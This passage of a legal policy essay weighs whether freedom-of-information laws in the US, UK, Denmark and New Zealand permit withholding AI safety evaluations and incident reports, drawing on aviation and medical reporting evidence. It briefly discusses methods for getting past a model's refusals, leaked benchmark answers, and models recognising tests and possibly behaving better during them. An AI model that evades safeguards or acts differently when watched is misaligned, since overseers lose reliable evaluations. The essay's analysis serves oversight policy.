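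In Donnelly's view, keeping the catch reports secret served the same public interest as disclosing them. The requester could say that the public needed to know whether fishers were wasting fish, but the ministry needed accurate reports to prevent the waste. A government tester could make the same argument about AI safety. The argument would be persuasive only if the tester acted on what it learned, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it did without seeing some of the information.

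Partial release can reduce the loss of future information. In a 2007 case about hospitals' reports of serious incidents, New Zealand's Ombudsman accepted that releasing the reports in full would deter medical staff from contributing, but found that removing identifying details would protect future supply. Removing such details would work less well for AI developers, because there are so few that readers might identify the company from the type of incident, and the request may name the company. Removing individual employees' names could still help, since employees often decide how frankly to write.

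The argument is hard to confine to a single document. If releasing one incident notification would make developers less candid, releasing almost any other might too. A body that accepts this reasoning every time in effect turns a harm test into a class exemption. Donnelly accepted the argument for the catch reports but insisted that each case be considered on its merits. Allen objected to the fisheries bill on similar grounds, because its exclusion would cover even footage of the worst failures by the ministry or the industry, footage that existing law would allow the public to see.

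### A voluntary CAISI test

Premise 2 clearly holds for voluntary testing. Premise 1 is also strong for unreleased models, which CAISI generally cannot get elsewhere. A developer unhappy about a disclosure could reduce the quantity of information CAISI receives by refusing the next test, delaying it until the model was on sale, or no longer providing versions with reduced safeguards. A loss of candour would mainly affect the developer's explanations and its own test results, since CAISI can observe the model directly.

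A developer's statement that it gave access only on condition of confidentiality would help prove premise 3. In the Commerce Commission case, Paterson could tell from the correspondence that the company would not have volunteered its results without confidentiality. NIST's announcement of its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention confidentiality. The agreements themselves, or emails from the negotiations, would be better evidence of what the companies insisted on.

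A developer would probably be most upset by the disclosure of CAISI's own finding that the developer's model is dangerous, which Exemption 4 generally does not cover. The future-flow argument's prediction that disclosure will discourage future submissions could therefore be most accurate for information the exemption does not protect. For the developer's own documents, the argument matters mainly to foreseeable harm, at least under the 2019 Washington ruling, which requires a risk to future submissions.

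### A required incident report

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Disclosure should therefore do little to reduce the number of reports, since developers that stopped reporting would break the law. They might still report fewer borderline events, because the developer is usually the first to decide whether an event is serious enough to count.

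A loss of candour is much more plausible. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could provide all of this in a paragraph that leaves out the cause of the incident, earlier warning signs and the failures of particular safeguards, which would probably be the most useful details for preventing another one. The law lets a developer amend its report when it learns more but does not require it to.

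Under the Australian guidance, the future-flow argument would probably fail here because the law requires the report. In New Zealand it might succeed, as it did for the catch reports. It may be better for an agency to split the document, releasing the facts that the law requires the developer to report and considering the argument only for details the developer volunteered. The developer would still have an incentive to write less, but would know in advance which parts were likely to become public.

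### A report that the law only encourages

The same California law encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving their less advanced models. The argument that disclosure would reduce the amount of information developers send is probably strongest for these reports. A developer has no legal duty to send one and, unlike with a government test, gets no technical help in return, so even a small risk of bad publicity might persuade its lawyers to advise against reporting.

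Premise 1 is weaker because the legislature evidently did not need this information enough to demand it. But a less advanced model can still cause harm, and officials may learn from its failures before a similar problem affects a more powerful model.

A voluntary report can also lack protection if nobody has agreed to keep it secret. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held in 2009 that a man could not make his letter to a minister confidential simply by marking it so, because the minister had never accepted it on those terms. A developer that reports at a government's invitation has a stronger case for protection, particularly if the invitation promises confidentiality. California went further and exempted critical incident reports submitted under the law from its public records act.

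Without such protection, the state might not notice the effect of a disclosure. If it received ten voluntary reports one year and two the next, it could not easily tell whether developers had fewer incidents or had chosen to report fewer of them.

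## What aviation and medical reporting show about future supply

Premise 3 of the future-flow argument is the prediction that disclosure makes suppliers hold back information. Aviation and medicine have had safety reporting systems for decades, so there is some evidence on whether this happens. The best test would be a case where a government changed what the public could see and kept everything else the same. But governments tend to change secrecy rules together with punishments, legal duties or reporting forms, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the reports.

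### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 an airliner hit high ground while approaching Washington, killing 92 people. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can use it to report anything they think unsafe, including their own mistakes.

The FAA funds ASRS but does not run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA chose NASA because it recognized that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the new system. The FAA had earlier offered immunity itself, promising in its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) not to punish people who reported near collisions they were involved in. That promise ended on 31 December 1971, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting*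 (1972).

NASA keeps the identities of people who file reports confidential. According to FLYING, a federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports to impose penalties, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The aviation writer Dyer says that someone who inadvertently breaks a rule and files a report within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but only once every five years.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. But it has kept reporters' identities confidential from the start, so there is no earlier period without confidentiality to compare with. A pilot who may have broken a rule also has a personal reason to file, because the report can prevent a suspension. NASA publishes much of what it learns and mainly conceals who sent each report,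 so the system's success is poor evidence that a government must keep the contents secret too.

Even a clear fall in reports can be hard to interpret. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting program separate from ASRS, received fewer reports, which could have reflected the season, better compliance or lower participation. The foundation thought lower participation might be the more likely cause because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025).

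### Denmark's disclosure and its secrecy law

Denmark provides the most direct evidence for the argument that disclosure reduces the future supply of information, because the change there came from a freedom-of-information law. In 1997 that law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of its occurrence reports, which describe events that may have affected flight safety without causing an accident. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, airlines and other operators complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

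Reporting was voluntary at the time, as it is for AI developers that share test results with CAISI or AISI. The accident investigators' reaction suggests that disclosure can make other public bodies more guarded. A foreign testing institute might react the same way if CAISI released information the institute had supplied.

But this account comes from one regulator, which gave a ratio without the underlying counts and later sought a secrecy law. Under the old system, people who reported could also be prosecuted, so pilots who stopped reporting in 1998 may have worried less about press coverage itself than about a prosecutor acting on it.

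Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001 to make flight safety reporting compulsory. The law gave immunity to people who filed within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It also made it an offence for officials to disclose the reports. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, the law exempts the reports from the freedom-of-information act.

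Reporting then rose. Denmark told an international aviation conference, in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), that reports of operational incidents in flight had increased by more than 75% and that the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

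Reporting by air traffic controllers increased much more. According to GAIN Working Group E, an international group that studied aviation safety culture, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the new reports therefore concerned less serious events, though these can still reveal a problem before it causes an accident.

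It is impossible to say how much of this increase came from secrecy, because reporting became legally required at the same time as it became safe. The air traffic control company also briefed its controllers extensively and set up a department of six investigators, who told people what became of their reports. Controllers asked about both confidentiality and punishment during the briefings.

The Danish public kept some access to this information. The authority publishes annual reports without identifying details, and since 2004 these have included its analysis and what it did in response.

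### Fear of prosecution

A Dutch case suggests that prosecution can reduce incident reporting even when access law does not change. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its takeoff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them, and controllers' incident reports still fell by 50%, according to the aviation journalist Moxon.

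Houtman's *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (2009) is a more systematic attempt to study the effect of prosecution. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining the country's air traffic control service. He interviewed 57 people, including pilots, controllers, prosecutors and judges, collected 35 questionnaires and examined 165 accident reports. He found that more forceful use of criminal law was associated with less willingness to report in some fields. His evidence is mostly people's stated willingness to report, not counts of reports before and after a change. European law was also making reporting compulsory at the time, which complicates the comparison.

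The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen claim that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports, and that threats of exposure, for example through court proceedings, caused a dramatic drop or a "complete drying-up". This supports premise 3 less broadly than it seems to, because part of their evidence is the Danish air traffic control experience and their example of exposure is a court case. The research supports the claim that fear of punishment discourages reporting much better than it supports the claim that publicity alone does.

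### Part 193 and the bird-strike database

One US law is based on the argument that disclosure can reduce the future supply of information. Under 49 U.S.C. 40123 and its rules in 14 CFR Part 193, the FAA can protect safety or security information that people provide voluntarily. It must first find that disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information, that receiving it helps the agency do its safety work, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's responsibilities. Once the FAA issues an order protecting the information, it generally cannot release it under FOIA.

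These findings cover a whole type of information, so the agency does not have to prove harm for each document, which the foreseeable harm standard would require. Part 193 works much like a class exemption, but only after the agency has given its reasons and, under the procedure it used for bird strikes, let the public comment.

The FAA has collected voluntary reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife since 1990. It initially assured the people submitting them that it would not make their reports public, although it published annual summaries and some of the data. On 15 January 2009, a US Airways jet landed in the Hudson River after birds disabled its engines, and the Associated Press asked for the database. Officials promised it within days, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *FAA wants bird strike records confidential*, but the FAA then proposed to keep the data secret.

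The FAA predicted in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) that airports and airlines might stop reporting if raw data cast unfair suspicion on them. Some airports report more thoroughly than others, which could make them look more dangerous. The FAA said it saw a "direct correlation" between protecting voluntary safety data and receiving it.

The FAA received 47 comments on its proposal to withhold bird-strike data from the public, most of them opposed, and dropped the proposal about a month after publishing it (FAA, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program; National Wildlife Aircraft Hazard Database*, 2009). Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, "Public disclosure is our job" (Air & Space Magazine, *FAA relents, will make bird strike data public*). The agency opened every field in the database, redacting only a small amount of private information such as personal phone numbers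 (AviationPros, *FAA Bird Strike Database Will Be Available to Public On Friday*, 2009).

Reported strikes rose instead of falling as predicted. The FAA counted 7,666 for 2007. AIN (2015) gives 11,399 for 2013, and the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) gives 22,372 for 2024. The agency has revised its counts over the years, so the figures are not perfectly comparable.

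The estimated share of wildlife strikes that people report rose from 42% in 2004–2008 to 47% in 2009–2013, according to AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase*. A defender of the FAA's original prediction could point out that growth in the number of reports slowed from about 9% a year between 1990 and 2007 to about 7% a year from 2007 to 2013. But the share is a better measure, because it does not rise merely when there are more birds or flights.

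Some evidence suggests that the reports also became more complete. More of them identified the species in the later period. They also increasingly covered small birds, which rarely damage aircraft. The FAA takes this as a sign that airports and pilots were documenting strikes more fully. People who had become guarded would probably have left such details out.

Other things also changed after 2009. The Hudson landing made pilots and airports more aware of bird strikes, the FAA promoted its online form, and in 2012 it told its own air traffic staff to report strikes. Publication might have deterred some people while these changes persuaded more to report. Still, the FAA broke an assurance of secrecy and voluntary reporting grew, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 3. The case is also a reason to be cautious when an agency predicts that its suppliers will withdraw, even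 though the agency knows them best.

### Medical devices

US law requires manufacturers to tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The FDA puts most of these reports in a public database called MAUDE, after removing patients' identities and confidential business information. It now receives more than two million reports a year. Publication has evidently not stopped the reports, but because they are mandatory, they are little evidence of whether companies would share information voluntarily if it might be published.

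For about two decades the FDA also kept many reports out of MAUDE through a program called alternative summary reporting, which let makers of some devices with well-known risks send periodic summaries instead of individual reports. The program was meant to reduce paperwork, not to obtain information that companies would otherwise have withheld.

In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that companies had filed at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. MAUDE listed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released the old summaries, which covered more than five million incidents.

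The form of reporting changed in 2019 along with the publicity, so comparing MAUDE totals before and after would not show whether publicity changed what companies disclosed. The case is more useful for premise 4, on whether the loss of information outweighs the public's gain. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have thought staplers much safer than the FDA's full data suggested. The secrecy brought the agency little extra information, because companies had to report anyway.

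### Medicines

The EMA, the EU's medicines agency, once generally refused to release clinical study reports, in which drug companies describe the methods and results of their trials. It began releasing them on request in 2010, after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, criticized its refusal to give reports to two researchers. In October 2014 it adopted a policy of publishing the reports without waiting for requests, starting with those in drug approval applications submitted from January 2015. It published the first ones in 2016, suspended most publication in 2018 while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023.

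Companies kept applying for approval. The EMA recommended 82 medicines for human use in 2014, 93 in 2015, 81 in 2016 and 92 in 2017. Since an application often takes more than a year, many of the medicines recommended in 2017 were probably submitted after the policy took effect.

The number of new medicines depends mostly on research that companies began years earlier, so these figures would not show a small deterrent effect. More importantly, a company that refused to submit its reports could not sell its drug in the EU. Even the companies that went to court to keep their reports confidential had already submitted them. International guidelines also prescribe what a clinical study report must contain, which gives companies less room to become vaguer. There is no comparable standard for incident notifications from AI developers.

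### What carries over to AI

The table compares these systems with voluntary testing of AI models by CAISI.

| System | Who supplies the information | Must they? | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual aviation workers | No | Mainly reporters' identities |
| Danish reports since 2001 | Individual aviation workers and airports | Yes | The reports, but not anonymized summaries |
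| US bird-strike database since 2009 | Pilots, airlines, airports and others | Mostly not | A few personal details |
| FDA device reports | Mainly manufacturers | Yes | Patients' identities and confidential business information |
| EMA clinical reports | Drug companies | Yes, to sell the drug | Patients' identities and some commercial details |
| CAISI testing | A few AI developers | No | Whatever FOIA exemptions cover |

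In the aviation systems, thousands of people decide whether to report, so one pilot who is too frightened to do so makes little difference. NASA can also publish an account of a near miss without revealing who was flying. CAISI depends on a handful of companies, so losing one would remove a large share of its information. But a company can weigh its long-term interest in testing more carefully than a pilot who is worried about losing a license.

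The aviation evidence may apply better to a developer's employees than to the company itself. An engineer who ignored warnings about an agent may write a vague account for fear of dismissal, regardless of access law. A rule protecting employees who report honestly could make such accounts more candid, although the company's lawyers might still edit them before they reached the government.

The distinction between immunity and secrecy applies more directly to AI reporting. If a developer mainly fears that a regulator or a plaintiff will use its report against it, the government could restrict those uses and still publish the substance, as NASA does. CAISI, like NASA, has no power to punish those who report to it. Immunity would not help a developer that mainly fears losing customers or revealing a design to competitors, and it could prevent people harmed by an AI system from proving their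 case.

The evidence from medicines and devices applies least to voluntary testing of AI models, because drug and device companies must supply the information to stay in business. It would be more relevant if a government required AI developers to submit evaluations before releasing a model.

Reporting to the bird-strike database is voluntary, like CAISI's testing, but a bird strike is rarely the fault of the person reporting it, and airports use the data to manage their own hazards and direct money to them. Routine capability scores resemble those reports in some ways, since developers also gain from testing. A notification that an agent escaped its restrictions is closer to a Danish pilot's account of a mistake, and the Danish reports were the ones that fell in number after disclosure.

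## Applying the harm test to an AI evaluation report

The future-flow argument is about documents that developers have not sent yet. When a public body already holds an evaluation report, officials also have to decide what releasing each part would do, whom it would harm, and whether an exemption covers that kind of harm. The sample file contains a five-part report on a model that its developer has not yet released. The testers wrote most of it, so the exemptions for supplied information cover little beyond the developer's own scores and technical details and the questions the developer lent. To withhold the rest, AISI or CAISI would need an exemption that fits the harm.

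### Capability scores

The model in the sample file completed 71 of 90 hacking tasks. If AISI released that figure now, the developer would be the most likely to be harmed, because competitors could adjust their launches or prices, or train their own models more on hacking tasks. Such harm is plausible when a handful of companies compete for the same customers, but the developer would still have to provide evidence of it.

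In the UK, section 43(2) could cover the testers' scores as well as the developer's, because that exemption does not depend on who produced the information. In the US, Exemption 4 would probably cover only the developer's own scores.

Criminals would learn little from the total score. It does not explain how to hack anything, and they cannot use an unreleased model. Once the model is on sale, a high score might attract some of them to it, but developers often publish such scores themselves.

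A task-by-task list of results is more sensitive than the total score because it would show competitors exactly where the model is weak and could expose part of the test. AISI could release the total and withhold the list.

### Test questions and methods

Releasing part (B) would mainly harm the testers. Information released under an access law is effectively available to everyone, so the questions could soon appear on the web, where developers collect text to train models. A later model could then score well by recalling the answers, and the testers would have to write new questions.

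Recent research supports most of that chain. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions. They gave each one a few solved examples and a question from a well-known test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the official answers, although the prompt did not contain them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public set of coding problems from 2021.

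The researchers then marked every reproduced answer wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 tests. ERNIE fell from first of the four models to last. This adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them, but it suggests how much a score can depend on earlier exposure to the test problems.

Scoring rules can leak as well. The same researchers found that the output of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, included grading rules missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. The counts are rough, because an automatic judge made them and each model had one attempt per task. Still, AISI might not protect its test if it removes the questions but leaves in the marking rules.

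Rewording the questions may not help either. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can point a model to the right answer even after a developer deletes the original questions from the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds to this list blog posts and teaching materials that keep the structure of a problem.

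A requester could reasonably reply that publication does not always spoil a test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9% of HumanEval, and none of the four models reproduced any complete question and answer from three of the other public tests. The requester could add that secrecy does not always protect a test, since *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even tests with restricted access may reach training data indirectly. AISI could answer that it cannot check what each developer trained on, and that a question it has never released is much less likely to be in the training data than one it has.

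The effect of contamination also depends on the test. A model that had memorized the answers to a hacking test would look more dangerous than it was, which might delay a harmless product. Memorizing a test of its refusals seems worse, because the model would look safer than it was.

Release could also help models recognize when they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if records of conversations came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Two of the paper's authors work at AISI, which has an interest in the result because a model that can spot a test could behave better during it than afterwards.

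This evidence gives only limited support for withholding part (B). The experiment measured whether models can recognize tests when asked, not whether they change their behavior. The models also recognized tests without seeing AISI's file, so officials would have to show that this release would make recognition easier.

No exemption specifically protects the integrity of an AI test. In the UK, the best fit is probably section 36, which protects the "effective conduct of public affairs". For a government department, a minister must first give a reasonable opinion that release would cause harm, and the public interest test then applies. AISI would have a good case, because it could describe what the test measures without releasing the questions. In the US, Exemption 4 could cover the questions the developer lent, if the developer kept them private. CAISI's own questions did not come from a company,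 and FOIA has no general exemption for keeping a government test usable. The exemption for internal deliberations would be an awkward fit for a finished test that CAISI uses regularly.

### Weaknesses in safeguards

Part (C) contains two methods for getting past the model's refusals, one of which still works. The people most at risk are those a criminal might attack with the model's help. The criminal would have to find the released page, have access to the model, use the method before the developer fixes it, and get help that was not available elsewhere. Before launch, almost nobody outside the company has access. But the harm test is a prediction, so if the launch is a few weeks away, officials should assume that more people will soon have access.

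Skilled attackers would gain the least from written instructions, because they could probably find a method themselves, as AISI's testers did with an OpenAI chatbot. People without that skill would gain more, and there are many more of them.

UK law has exemptions for this kind of harm in section 31, on crime, and section 38, on health and safety. AISI should not find it hard to justify withholding the working method under either section if it can explain how somebody would use it. Withholding the method the developer has blocked is harder to justify. That method might still work on other companies' models, but AISI would need evidence of that.

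US law is a much worse fit, because under *Seife* only harm to the supplier's own commercial or financial interests counts for Exemption 4. Harm to a hospital that loses its records to an attacker would not count. CAISI could argue that misuse would lose the developer customers, but that harm is small compared with the harm to the victims, and the argument would fail for a model that the developer had abandoned. Exemption 4 probably would not apply anyway, because the testers discovered the methods themselves. FOIA does protect investigative techniques and people's physical safety, but only in records compiled for law enforcement.

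Officials would therefore have to look for another law, or classify the information. One possibility is the law on cooperative research and development agreements between federal laboratories and outside partners. It lets a laboratory protect some of its own results for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential business information had the partner supplied them. NIST lists an agreement of this type between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit. But CAISI's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding, and the government has not published the terms of the current ones, so it is unclear whether this law would apply. If it did, it could also cover the testers' scores in part (A).

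### Technical details of the model

The harm from releasing part (D) is the easiest to prove. Competitors could copy the model's architecture or the design of its safety filters, and could estimate the developer's costs from the computing power it used in training. They have the motive and the expertise, and the developer can point to the paragraphs that would help them. Section 41, section 43(2) and Exemption 4 cover this kind of information.

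The filter design is also sensitive because it could help somebody get past the filters, so in the UK, AISI could cite section 31 as well. This would matter if the developer lost interest in protecting the design, for example because it had switched to a different one while customers were still using the old model.

### The evaluators' conclusions

The testers concluded in part (E) that the model would give real help to a skilled attacker. Disclosing this finding could easily cost the developer money. Cautious businesses might delay buying the model, and if the developer was about to sell shares, investors might offer less. These losses would be real and would follow fairly directly from the disclosure. It is less clear whether the law counts them as harm, because they would come from people learning something true about the product.

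The closest US precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *United Technologies Corporation v. United States Department of Defense* (2010). Two Connecticut reporters asked for government evaluations of quality control at Sikorsky, the maker of Black Hawk helicopters, and Pratt & Whitney, an engine maker. The Defense Department decided to release the evaluations with some redactions, and both companies sued. They feared that competitors would use the findings to discredit them, especially with foreign customers, who would overreact because they did not know how strict the department's inspectors were.

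The court held that Exemption 4 does not protect against "mere embarrassment in the marketplace or reputational injury". The harm had to come from competitors using proprietary information in their own businesses. But the companies won on a different argument. Even after redaction, the documents identified particular parts and described the timing and criteria of inspections, so they appeared to reveal how the companies built and inspected aircraft. The department had not explained why competitors could not use this information, so the court sent the case back. On that reasoning, CAISI could not withhold its verdict on a model merely because it was damaging, but it would have to look carefully at any technical detail in the explanation.

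The decision now carries less authority because it applied the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court abandoned in *Argus Leader*. The later *Seife* ruling also refers to the supplier's "commercial or financial interests", which could include lost sales. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, argues that *Argus Leader* has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, but that two later appeals court decisions interpret the exemption in ways that can limit this. It seems unsettled whether customers' reaction to an accurate finding is enough to show foreseeable harm. CAISI would rarely reach that question for part (E), because the conclusions are its own.

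Congress has given banks a protection that AI companies lack. FOIA's Exemption 8 covers reports on the examination of financial institutions, and loss of confidence in a bank has counted as harm under it. In a 2022 ruling about HSBC, a judge noted that disclosure might undermine public confidence in the bank, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Leopold v. DOJ*. An appeals court later overturned the ruling for other reasons.

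The developer's argument is stronger under UK law. Section 43(2) protects commercial interests in general, and damage to a company's reputation can count if there is evidence that it would lose the company business. But the exemption is subject to the public interest test, and the developer's best evidence of harm would also help the requester, because buyers and investors seem to need a finding more if it would change their minds.

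### Findings that might mislead

Officials could also argue that releasing uncertain results would mislead the public, and AI evaluation results are often uncertain. If the 90 hacking tasks are a fair sample of such tasks, a score of 71 is compatible with a true success rate between about 69% and 86%. NIST has argued that evaluators should be explicit about the statistical model they use to analyze results.

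A reassuring score might also mean only that the testers used too small a computing budget. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI itself has said that lower-budget evaluations can underestimate what a model can do, and that estimates of cyber risk should always take account of the computing budget.

Evaluation results are also open to doubt when models recognize that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had said too often that it thought it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

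Access laws usually treat the risk of misunderstanding as a reason to add an explanation. The right of access covers whatever information a body holds, whether or not it is correct, and being open to misunderstanding is not normally a ground for refusal. A harm test also requires that release would cause the harm, and if a covering note would prevent the misunderstanding, secrecy is unnecessary. If uncertainty were enough, officials could withhold almost any scientific report, so the ICO generally gives the argument little weight. The US exemption for internal deliberations makes some allowance for it, since courts have accepted that releasing reasons an agency considered and then dropped could confuse the public. That exemption might cover an early draft of part (E) but not the final version.

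A useful note for the sample file would take half a page. It could give the 69–86% range, the computing budget, the date and version of the model, and any changes the developer has made since, and say whether the model showed signs of recognizing the test. Some news reports would omit these details, just as they would omit details from a press release.

CAISI has less opportunity than AISI to provide context in other ways. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented an executive order. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISI could still include an explanation in its letter to the requester.

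### Sensitivity that changes within weeks

AI developers release new models much faster than public authorities answer access requests. If a request had reached a UK authority on 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, the normal deadline for a reply would have been 29 September. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Disputed requests usually take much longer than four weeks. Seife asked for the FDA's drug records in December 2016 and got his appeal ruling in August 2022.

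The parts of the sample file would age at different rates:

- The scores in part (A) lose most of their commercial value once the model is on sale and competitors can test it themselves.
- The test questions in part (B) stay sensitive for as long as the testers want to reuse them, which could be years.
- The working method in part (C) becomes more dangerous when the developer releases the model, and less so when it fixes the weakness. If the developer publishes the model's weights, people can keep using an unfixed copy indefinitely.
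- The filter design in part (D) stays sensitive while later models use it.
- The conclusions in part (E) matter most to buyers around the launch, so a long delay deprives the public of most of their value.

Courts and tribunals add to the delay because they assess a refusal on the circumstances at the time of the request or the refusal, so a judge could uphold it years after the reason for it has gone. A public body could reduce the delay by saying when it expects the information to stop being sensitive, for example on the day the model is released, so that the requester knows when to ask again.

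An official could also err in the other direction by releasing the method in part (C) because nobody could yet use the model. The official's prediction would hold for that week but not for the next month.

### One page, partly released

Partial release lets officials avoid many of these problems. Suppose that part (C) fills a single page and that AISI goes through it sentence by sentence. It might decide as follows:

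1. **How many weaknesses the testers found, and how long it took.** AISI releases this. It tells the public something about the strength of the safeguards and gives an attacker no instructions.
2. **The steps of the method that still works.** AISI removes all of them under sections 31 and 38, including the examples of what the testers typed and what the model replied.
3. **The steps of the method that the developer has fixed.** AISI removes these if the same method works on other models. Otherwise it releases a general description.
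4. **A sentence on why the safety filter failed.** It repeats something the developer explained in confidence about the filter's design, so AISI removes it under section 41.
5. **The testers' rating of how serious each weakness is.** AISI releases this, because the rating is its own judgment and reveals nothing about the method.
6. **Whether each weakness has been fixed.** AISI releases this for the first weakness. For the second, it might wait until the developer has fixed it, because a statement that a method exists could encourage people to look for it.

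The reader would learn that AISI found two serious ways past the safeguards, how quickly it found them, and that the developer has fixed one. Item 6 is the hardest to decide. Customers have a strong interest in knowing that a product still has a serious weakness, and that fact alone would help an attacker only slightly. If the developer had already launched the model without a fix, the case for telling customers would be even stronger.

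US law also favors this approach in principle. The D.C. Circuit (2025) thought the harm from disclosing discussions about the selection of a military judge was "manifest", but it still sent the case back to the trial court because the government had not shown that it had released every part it could. In *Leopold v. DOJ* (2024), the same court held that the Justice Department had to explain why even a redacted report would do harm.

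The *Leopold* dispute also shows how far judges can differ about redactions. HSBC had accepted criminal charges over its controls on money laundering and agreed to an independent monitor, who delivered a report of more than 1,000 pages in January 2015. The government and the bank argued that publication would give criminals a "road map" to the bank's weaknesses. Judge John Gleeson, who was overseeing the case against HSBC, thought much of the report too general to help them. In 2016 he ordered its release with redactions to cover employees' identities, details of how criminals could exploit the bank, and the names of countries. Five of the six country reports would have stayed secret.

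An appeals court reversed that order, ruling that the report was not a court document, and did not consider the redactions. The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed then requested the report under FOIA. After the 2024 ruling, Judge Rudolph Contreras read the version with Gleeson's redactions. He decided that releasing any portion of it would cause foreseeable harm (*Leopold v. DOJ*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The journalists have appealed. The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce support the government in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*.

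The two judges applied different law, and the FOIA ruling depended on Exemption 8, which has no counterpart for AI. But officials who want to withhold a whole AI evaluation will probably cite that ruling, since the monitor's report and an AI evaluation both describe a company's weaknesses that criminals could exploit. The requester's best answer is that the monitor himself thought he could produce a redacted version that would not damage his work, although he also thought it would lack "critical context".

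In practice, agencies can be reluctant to release anything. In October 2026 the White House and other agencies told the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that they could not release any part of 30 records about the voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Londoño had argued in August that the government could protect details useful to attackers with targeted restrictions, and that it had no good reason to hide the evaluation criteria or the definition of a covered model (*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, 2026).

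### Harmless pieces that combine

Officials sometimes refuse partial release because the remaining pieces, though harmless separately, would reveal something sensitive in combination. This is often called the mosaic argument, and it has succeeded in some cases. A Department of Justice summary describes an appeals court's decision that notices of seized imports were exempt because somebody could combine them with public information to reveal an importer's entire distribution network. In *United Technologies*, Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney similarly claimed that experts at competing firms could put together details that looked meaningless to a layperson.

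The argument is plausible for some AI records. If AISI released the date on which it found a weakness and the part of the product it affected, a capable attacker might work out what the weakness was by comparing the versions before and after the fix. People who had not updated would be at risk. A list of topics from one request, some scoring rules from another and a few sample questions from a third might be enough to reconstruct much of a test. Officials can reasonably consider what they have already released, since otherwise a requester could obtain the whole file one paragraph at a time.

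Anyone who argues that a piece of information would be harmful in combination with others should identify the other pieces, show that people can get them, and explain what the combination would reveal. In the Oxford vehicles case, the Information Commissioner accepted an argument of this kind for the identification numbers but not for the rest of the information. Releasing a piece of information is not dangerous if it would be harmful only in combination with something the developer will keep secret.

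Without those requirements, officials could use the argument to withhold every sentence of a report, because almost any detail might be useful to somebody who already knew enough. The argument is least convincing for general conclusions like those in part (E), because someone who learns that a model would help a skilled attacker is not much closer to knowing how to get that help.

### Results for the sample file

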